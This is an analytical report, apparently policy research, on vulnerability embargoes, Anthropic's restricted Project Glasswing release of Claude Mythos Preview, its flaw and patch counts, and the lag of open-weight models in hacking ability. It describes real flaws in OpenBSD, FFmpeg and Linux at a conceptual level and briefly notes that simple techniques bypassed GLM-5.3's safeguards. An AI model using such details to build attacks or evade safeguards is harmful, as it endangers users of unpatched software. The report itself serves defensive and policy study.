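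After an investigation, Microsoft restricted a whole class of members, whether or not a particular company had leaked anything. Firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, now get only general written descriptions instead of proof-of-concept code (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, defends the change by pointing to China's repeated use of Microsoft flaws in its hacking. The restriction probably also gives people who rely on Chinese security products weaker or later protection.

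### A two-week limit, and rules for many parties

The linux-distros list allows much shorter embargoes than the processor companies used. Openwall, the project that hosts the list, sets a maximum of 14 days in its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* and prefers fewer than seven. To join, the maker of an operating system needs users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. A known member of the community must also vouch for the applicant, and each application is discussed publicly. The track-record requirement is sensible because a week's notice hardly helps users if their vendor takes months to fix anything.

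Members of the linux-distros list may share details of an unpublished flaw only with colleagues who need them to prepare the fix. Except in rare extreme cases, they may not use the details to protect their own servers early or give customers the fix before publication. The large cloud companies had protected most of their customers by the time Meltdown and Spectre became public, which these rules would not have allowed. Anyone who leaks the details must urgently tell the list and investigate how far the information spread.

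Openwall (2026) publishes data on how long the embargoes last. From January to October 2026, the list received 139 reports, with a median embargo of 6.7 days and an average of 8.6. Some embargoes exceeded the limit. The longest gap before public posting was 58 days, for a report that came with a request for a 90-day embargo and that the public notice labelled "AI slop". Other embargoes ended almost immediately. In May, the reporter of a serious Linux flaw called Dirty Frag asked for five days of secrecy, but the details were public after four hours.

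*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) gives general guidance for embargoes that involve many companies. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published it because its earlier advice had mostly covered one finder dealing with one vendor. HackerOne's summary lists six principles, among them building relationships in advance, minimising exposure, using a coordinator when appropriate and responding quickly to early disclosure. The DNS vendors had done most of this in 2008. The guidance seems especially relevant to the case of the processor companies, which left out CERT/CC and had to publish six days early.

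### Members, size and deadlines

CERT/CC warns that larger and longer embargoes leak more often. To illustrate, suppose each party independently has a 0.1% chance per week of leaking the secret. With *n* parties over *t* weeks, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿᵗ. Over 14 weeks, that is about 20% for 16 parties and 88% for 150. Cutting the 150-party embargo to two weeks lowers the chance to 26%. A large group can therefore be fairly safe if it works fast, which is roughly the approach linux-distros takes.

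The DNS vendors kept the secret better than this invented rate would suggest, perhaps partly because a leak would have exposed their own customers. Matasano had been told in order to settle an argument and had no DNS product to repair. Estimating the risk of a leak from the number of members alone may therefore understate the risk from those with little to lose, although one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

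Embargo organisers have a good reason to favour large firms, because warning one big cloud company can protect many users while adding only one more party that could leak. But early warning also gives that company an advantage over its competitors. In January 2018, a customer choosing between Amazon and Joyent could see that Amazon was largely protected while Joyent was scrambling to respond, and much of that difference came from Intel's choice of whom to tell. An organiser can avoid this effect by using admission rules like those of linux-distros, which cover how quickly a vendor fixes flaws but not its size.

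Deadlines help most when someone outside the vendors controls them. The vendors could not easily postpone Kaminsky's conference talk. But the companies affected by Meltdown and Spectre had a say in the disclosure date, and the embargo grew from 90 days to more than 180. The extension may well have been necessary, because publishing in September would have left users with unfinished fixes. A deadline also doesn't guarantee a good patch, as Microsoft's first SharePoint patch showed.

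### Where the comparison with a restricted model breaks down

An embargo covers one flaw, or a few related ones, that its members already know about. The 2008 flaw affected DNS software, so CERT/CC could work out whom to invite by asking which vendors had written their own. But nearly everyone who writes or runs software has a reason to want a model that finds flaws in almost any program, so its developer has to choose recipients on other grounds.

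Fixing the flaws a model finds also has no obvious end. Each DNS vendor knew what it had to change and could test whether the change worked, but a company that fixes everything a model finds in March may run the model for longer in April and find more. Setting a date for general release would still put pressure on vendors, as Kaminsky's talk did, but nobody could say on that date that the software was ready.

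The number of flaws has already changed embargoes. In 2008 the makers of DNS software spent 14 weeks on a single flaw. On 16 September 2026 Vixie's former organisation, the Internet Systems Consortium, published 14 vulnerabilities in its DNS program, BIND, little more than a day after it warned the linux-distros mailing list. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, sent the list advance notice of four flaws in March and 24 in October. Openwall's tables don't record how many of these AI found, but *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described open-source projects as facing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models.

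A restricted model is easier to control than a secret in one respect. Kaminsky couldn't take back the details of the DNS flaw once Matasano knew them, but a developer can cut off a customer that misuses a closed model. The customer will still know about any flaws it has already found.

An embargo also depends on outsiders not finding the same flaw first. In 2008, De Boer needed only 51 hours to find the DNS flaw, using the public announcement as a hint, and AI may shorten that time or remove the need for a hint. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily rediscover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Coopersmith (2026) replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers seemed to agree.

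The Linux developer Willy Tarreau went further, arguing there that embargoes now harm security because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. Tarreau thinks a determined attacker can find the same flaws by running a small model several times, and that larger models only find them faster. If so, restricting the best model lets defenders find flaws sooner but doesn't keep attackers from finding them too, and defenders lose their head start whenever a finished patch waits for an agreed release date. Tarreau now releases fixes without an embargo, after removing unneeded details from the accompanying notes. Many other maintainers still think a few days' warning is worth having, judging by the 22 embargoed reports linux-distros received in October 2026, as many as in any other month that year.

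## Project Glasswing: Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when many of its members had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks.

### Members, terms and reasons

Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including itself. The other 11 were the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement did not name them. Most of the named partners fit IAPS's description of keystone defenders, because they have large security teams and much of the world depends on their products.

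Members could use the model on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and simulate break-ins. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Members were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

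Anthropic also donated $4 million. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The programme offered 25 times as much in credits as in cash. Credits help people find flaws and draft patches, but volunteers with many reports to check also need time or colleagues. In August Anthropic committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

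Anthropic restricted the model partly because it expected rivals to match it soon, but the model's skill at building exploits was also a major reason. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by its ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts in an earlier test on flaws in Firefox. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked it overnight to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit in the morning.

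Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to block such requests from the public. It planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model first, and said it did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available.

### The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues described had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. It was in the code for TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. TCP numbers every byte so that the receiver can report to the sender which ones have arrived. If a computer sends bytes 1 to 20 and only 11 to 14 go missing, the receiver can acknowledge 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, and the sender needs to resend only 11 to 14.

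OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. When an acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes any gap that the acknowledgement fills, and it adds a new gap to the end of the list if later bytes are missing. If one acknowledgement made it delete the only gap and also add a new one, it would try to attach the new gap to the deleted entry, and the machine would crash.

This should never happen, because the acknowledged range would have to start at or before the gap and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the gap. But TCP's numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Suppose the gap starts at 2 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 4. Then 9 o'clock is both five hours before 2 and five hours after 4. OpenBSD checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start, so an attacker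 could send a start number about half a cycle away, satisfy both conditions, and crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP.

The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

A number with two meanings also caused the flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video. The common video format H.264 divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each small block of pixels belongs to, and it marks positions that belong to no slice with the number 65,535. But a frame could have enough slices that one of them was also numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat a nonexistent neighbouring block as part of that slice and write data outside the memory set aside for it.

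Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the bug, presumably because they never built a frame with 65,536 slices. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes and would probably struggle to build an exploit.

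The model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of the machine. Attackers often need more than one flaw because the kernel has its own protections. One of them places the kernel at a random location in memory each time the machine starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where to write. According to a summary by SOCRadar, a security company, the model got past this protection by chaining two, three and sometimes four flaws. In a typical chain of this kind, one flaw reveals a location in memory and another lets the attacker change what is stored there.

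Anthropic has since published details of two Linux flaws that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges. Both are use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. By then an attacker may have filled that memory with their own data.

These three examples show how well the model searches code that experts and automated tools have examined for years, but it also found more dangerous flaws. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes machines, and the Linux attack requires an account on the machine. A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was more serious because it let an attacker with no account take complete control of a file server. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a particular bank. Anthropic says billions of devices use wolfSSL. Maintainers have patched all the flaws described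 here.

### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, halfway through the promised 90 days. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and far fewer flaws had been repaired than found.

| Stage | Flaws | Whose judgement the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | The model's |
| Estimated to be high or critical severity | 6,202 | The model's |
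| Of these, assessed by people | 1,752 | Does not apply |
| Of these, valid | 1,587 | Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic |
| Of these, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same reviewers |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Maintainers or reviewers where available, otherwise the model |
| Of these, patched | 75 | Maintainers' fixes, some of which Anthropic found by using Claude to look for them |

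Reviewers had read only 1,752 of the 6,202 findings, so the smaller number is no evidence that the other 4,450 were wrong. They confirmed 1,094 of the findings they read, or 62.4%, as high or critical severity. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings, which gives about 3,870, and stated that the model was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" serious flaws in open-source code.

The estimate assumes that the unread findings will hold up as often as those already reviewed. It may be too high, because in April Anthropic was sending its most severe findings to reviewers first. If only 40% of the remaining 4,450 held up, the total would be about 2,900. But the estimate also leaves out any serious flaws that the model wrongly rated as medium or low.

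The model's severity ratings also look less reliable than they did in the sample that experts checked in April. By May, reviewers had judged nearly a third of the valid findings in the table to be less severe than the model had rated them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings that both the model and maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers often know things that are hard to tell from the code, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty part in normal use.

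The 530 reported flaws include some that reviewers had not confirmed. Another 827 serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, bringing the total to 1,357, more than the 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed. One reason for the difference is that some maintainers had asked to receive findings without waiting for review. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these unreviewed findings, including 175 that the model rated as serious. A message on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) quotes the same day's totals for all severities as 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, with 97 patched. About seven in ten of the reports had therefore gone out without an independent human check.

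Anthropic gave three explanations for why only 75 serious flaws had been patched. Most reports were still well within the 90 days that maintainers get before publication, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, which makes the fixes easy to miss. The third, Anthropic admitted, was that the model was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably covers only flaws already patched, which would leave out the slowest cases.

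### Why companies patched faster than volunteers

The partners reported much faster progress. After a month, most of them had each found hundreds of high or critical flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Anthropic credits that total to the partners in one passage and to itself and the partners in another, so it is unclear whether the total includes some of the open-source findings. Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

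Some members gave more detail. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks shipped a release with over five times its usual number of patches. Mozilla's figure is the most informative of these because it is a count of fixed vulnerabilities, and Firefox updates automatically on most people's computers.

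Even companies without access to Mythos Preview could patch quickly. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it with a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching mostly because the companies were fixing their own code, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who hears about the flaw through coordinated disclosure.

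A company can assign a flaw in its own software to paid engineers who already know the program. They don't have to convince a stranger that the flaw matters or agree on a publication date, and if the software runs on the company's own servers, they can install the fix too. In a later example, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be much smaller than a serious vulnerability.

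Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. The request was reasonable if nobody else was likely to find the same flaws soon. A report that a maintainer can't read for two months doesn't help users in the meantime. But holding reports back also prevents maintainers from picking out the most urgent ones, and the delay becomes more dangerous as attackers' tools improve.

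Maintainers could get more done if AI also wrote reliable patches. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches. However, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found serious problems with patches from two models available to verified security professionals, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They tested the models on six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities, varying how much information the models had, what instructions they got and whether they could revise their patches after feedback. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known attack route and did not wrongly change what the program did.

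Both models had a low success rate. Many patches blocked one way to trigger the flaw but left others open, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The success rate may be lower than PatchAgent's high repair rate because the six flaws were unusually difficult and because an incomplete patch can pass the usual checks. Mierczuk and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview, which may do better. Their results still suggest that an engineer who knows the program needs to read each patch, so maintainers would spend less time writing patches and more time checking them.

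### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly absent from the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of the members' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure is Anthropic's own estimate and does not apply to every member, so it is more useful as a description of the group than as an entry rule. It also favours suppliers over the organisations that use their products. Hardly any water company serves 100 million people, but an attack on a firm that sells control software to thousands of them might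 well affect that many. Many of the new members were vendors of this kind, which fits IAPS's advice to reach poorly equipped operators through their suppliers.

Anthropic did not name the new members, so outsiders could not check how it had applied these standards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported, citing its sources, that the new members included Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, a data management company.

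The expansion was large for the programme, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as it had admitted. It also expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic set no date for the end of the restricted period, which depended on safeguards it had yet to develop. It said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

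### Counting the fixes in November

By November the number of patches had grown several times over, but the backlog of findings had grown too. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard covers findings of all severities in open-source software, from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
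| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates a day, while maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three patches a day. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. At three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining reported flaws. This estimate is rough because some reports are wrong and others describe flaws that maintainers will reasonably decide not to fix.

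VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by the researcher Patrick Garrity, was harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, had been following Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries on 2 November, only 217 were marked "fixed". Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

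Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November. On the same day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and found that both the 217 and the 629 were genuine. The larger number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, and only 217 of those had the status "fixed" in the ledger. The difference matters most for VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September, because the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629.

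VulnCheck also treated the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so most of these are probably cases of its models finding the same flaw twice. The September review offers better evidence for Garrity's concern, since it found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

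VulnCheck had a stronger case when it questioned the 94.2% true-positive rate that Anthropic reported. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about a sixth of all candidates. It also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that a maintainer may not consider worth fixing. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of the programme's effect.

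VulnCheck also objected that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic. Garrity took this as a reason to doubt how dangerous the model's findings were. But the low number could equally mean that early reporting worked, because maintainers had the chance to patch these flaws before attackers learned of them. VulnCheck's and Anthropic's counts of fixes both leave out most of what the partners did, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without the flaws appearing in the ledger.

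By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed only about 6,000. It described itself in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them. In response, it launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans a project for free and sends the findings straight to the maintainers without human review. These findings carry no compulsory 90-day deadline.

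Early results varied widely. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a trial in which professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit.

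Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had a much worse experience. Anthropic sent the project 45 reports. By early November curl had published 34 of them. It had rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged the other nine. Earlier in the year, hours of checking had reduced five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview to one minor flaw. Part of the difference may be that curl's maintainers know what their program is supposed to protect against, while outside testers have to guess. Curl has also been examined closely for years, so it may have few serious flaws left to find.

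OSS Scanner does little for the maintainers who had asked for fewer reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for everyone else from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, starting in January 2027. Patches take two weeks on average, so a maintainer with one such flaw could probably meet that deadline, but one who receives dozens of reports at once would have to spend much of the 30 days working out which are real.

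## How long the head start lasts: measurements of open-weight and rival models

By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The danger from the rest depends on when attackers get a model that can find and exploit them. An open-weight model would suit attackers best, since they could run it without a provider monitoring them. Several research groups therefore measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

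### Turning test scores into months

Testers give an open-weight model and a series of closed models the same tasks. They find the earliest closed model that does at least as well as the open one, then count the months between the two release dates. If an open model released in June scores 60, and closed models scored 50 in November, 60 in February and 80 in April, the lag is four months. The calculation doesn't predict when an open model will score 80.

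The measured lag can be very sensitive to small differences in score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Two Chinese open models from April 2026, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, score 149.9 and 151.6. GLM-5.1 scores just below GPT-5, so its lag is eight months. Kimi K2.6 scores above GPT-5, so it is matched with Gemini 3 Pro and its lag is five months. These lags differ by three months even though the two open models' scores differ by less than two points, and the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide. Epoch AI's own average lag for the best open models since January 2026 is four months, shorter than either figure, so the group probably uses a looser rule for what counts as a match.

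### The AI Security Institute's July study

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimates of how far open-weight models trail the most capable models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

AISI first used 70 short tasks, which included finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a compiled program does. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran a fuller set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open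 model still matched the same closed models.

The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Closest match on short tasks | Closest match on the network | Cost of one network run |
|---|---|---|---|
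| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag on the network, which was at least seven months, since Sonnet 4.5 was not the best closed model of its time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and because a model with the hacking skill for the next step may still stall through poor long-term planning.

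The low prices may matter as much as the lag. A network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, and an attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for that amount. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Extra attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally, but not when it can never complete a step.

Safeguards barely interfered with the testing. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter than measured.

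### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open-weight models as trailing the frontier by about three months overall in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap was wider on cyber tasks alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier.

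Part of the difference comes from the tests. A general index also covers subjects such as mathematics and science, where open models may be closer to the frontier. But hacking is not always their weaker area. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber skills matched those of a closed model from February 2026, while its overall ability matched that of one from December 2025.

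The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted from, because a lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out and grows until the next one. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described Barry's result in *The Epoch Brief* as a comparison between the best open model at that time and the top closed models of 6–7 months earlier. Counting back from that day gives late March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. If it counted from August, that also gives April, so the two estimates may describe nearly the same level of skill.

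Old benchmarks can hide a gap between models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging every generation of models on one fixed set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular era. AISI's basic cyber tasks have this problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every leading model had solved all of them by February 2026.

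Another approach is to measure how long a human would take to do the tasks a model can complete. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* summarises a study in which ten security professionals helped estimate those times for 291 offensive tasks. By this measure GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, trailed by 5.7 months, which is within AISI's range.

### A rival closed model after 16 days

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. No model before Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%.

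Ten runs are far too few to tell a 20% success rate from a 30% one. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded 6 times in 10 while GPT-5.5 succeeded 3 times. Even if the two models were equally good, a difference that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version showed a clearer advantage on AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it was the first model to complete.

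Axios reports that Anthropic had expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to match its model. GPT-5.5 proved that forecast wrong almost immediately, but OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and loosened them only for vetted defenders. A rival closed model ends the head start only if attackers get past its safeguards or gain access meant for someone else. Anthropic's members therefore depended on OpenAI's precautions as well as Anthropic's, and each further developer added another set of precautions they had to rely on. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones.

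### When open models reached the same level

AISI cautioned in July that the lag it had measured could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The first evidence came within weeks, from Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only 100 days after the Glasswing announcement, but in just one of ten runs. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result an exploit can have there, which lets an attacker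 run any program. The most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

If the true success rate is one in ten and the runs are independent, an attacker who made ten runs would have a 65% chance of getting in at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and on a real network these might stop the attacker after an early failure.

GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, about 143 days after the Glasswing announcement. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from a large body of data. If so, a developer can add a lot of hacking skill to an open model in two months without repeating the most expensive part of training.

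In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) says that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". It also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress a competitor's weak safeguards, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how close that competitor came to its own best-known model.

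Long attacks remained harder for GLM-5.3. The security research company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate test that was not identical. By then the best closed models were well ahead of April's Mythos Preview, so the comparison is better evidence of how far GLM-5.3 still lagged than of whether it had caught up with Mythos Preview. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) cites early results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model with weights due in early November, might be stronger still.

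In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It is still unclear whether many will do so by then, but an attacker needs only one equally capable model. Anthropic's own evidence indicates that anyone could download such a model less than three months after the forecast.

### Small models and the right piece of code

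Some sceptics think attackers never needed to wait for a model like GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed in June to beat Mythos on several tests. Aisle sells a system that competes with such models, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Some also argue that, when given the relevant code, small open models can recognise some of the bugs Mythos Preview found.

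That is plausible, but selecting the code for the model removes much of the work. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions, of which 20 contain a flaw, and a small model flags 90% of the flawed functions and 10% of the sound ones. A test on only the flawed functions would show the 90% detection rate but none of the false alarms. Run on the whole program, the model would flag 18 flawed functions and 1,998 sound ones, and someone would have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

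An agent can do some of that sorting by testing each alarm, so a small model inside a well-designed system might do much better than it would alone. Aisle offers roughly this kind of system. A fair comparison would give both systems the whole program and the same budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also different skills. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in its headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. On the Chrome test, which gives the model a flaw and its patch and requires it to build an exploit, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Both results could be right, in which case defenders outside Glasswing could already have found many of the same flaws with an open model, while less skilled attackers still needed something better to exploit them.

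A published patch does show attackers the relevant code, and GLM-5.3 has built working Firefox exploits from such fixes, as Ament and colleagues showed.

### A timeline for a single flaw

Suppose a member of a restricted programme finds a flaw on day 1. The software's developer releases a patch on day 80, and the finder publishes the technical details 45 days later, on day 125. AISI's lags of four and seven months are about 120 and 210 days.

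If attackers get an equal open model on day 120, the patch is 40 days old. At Verizon's median of 43 days, it will take until day 123 for half of organisations to install it. On day 125, the finder publishes details that show attackers exactly how the flaw works. If the open model arrives on day 210 instead, users have had 130 days to install the patch, and the details have been public for 85 days.

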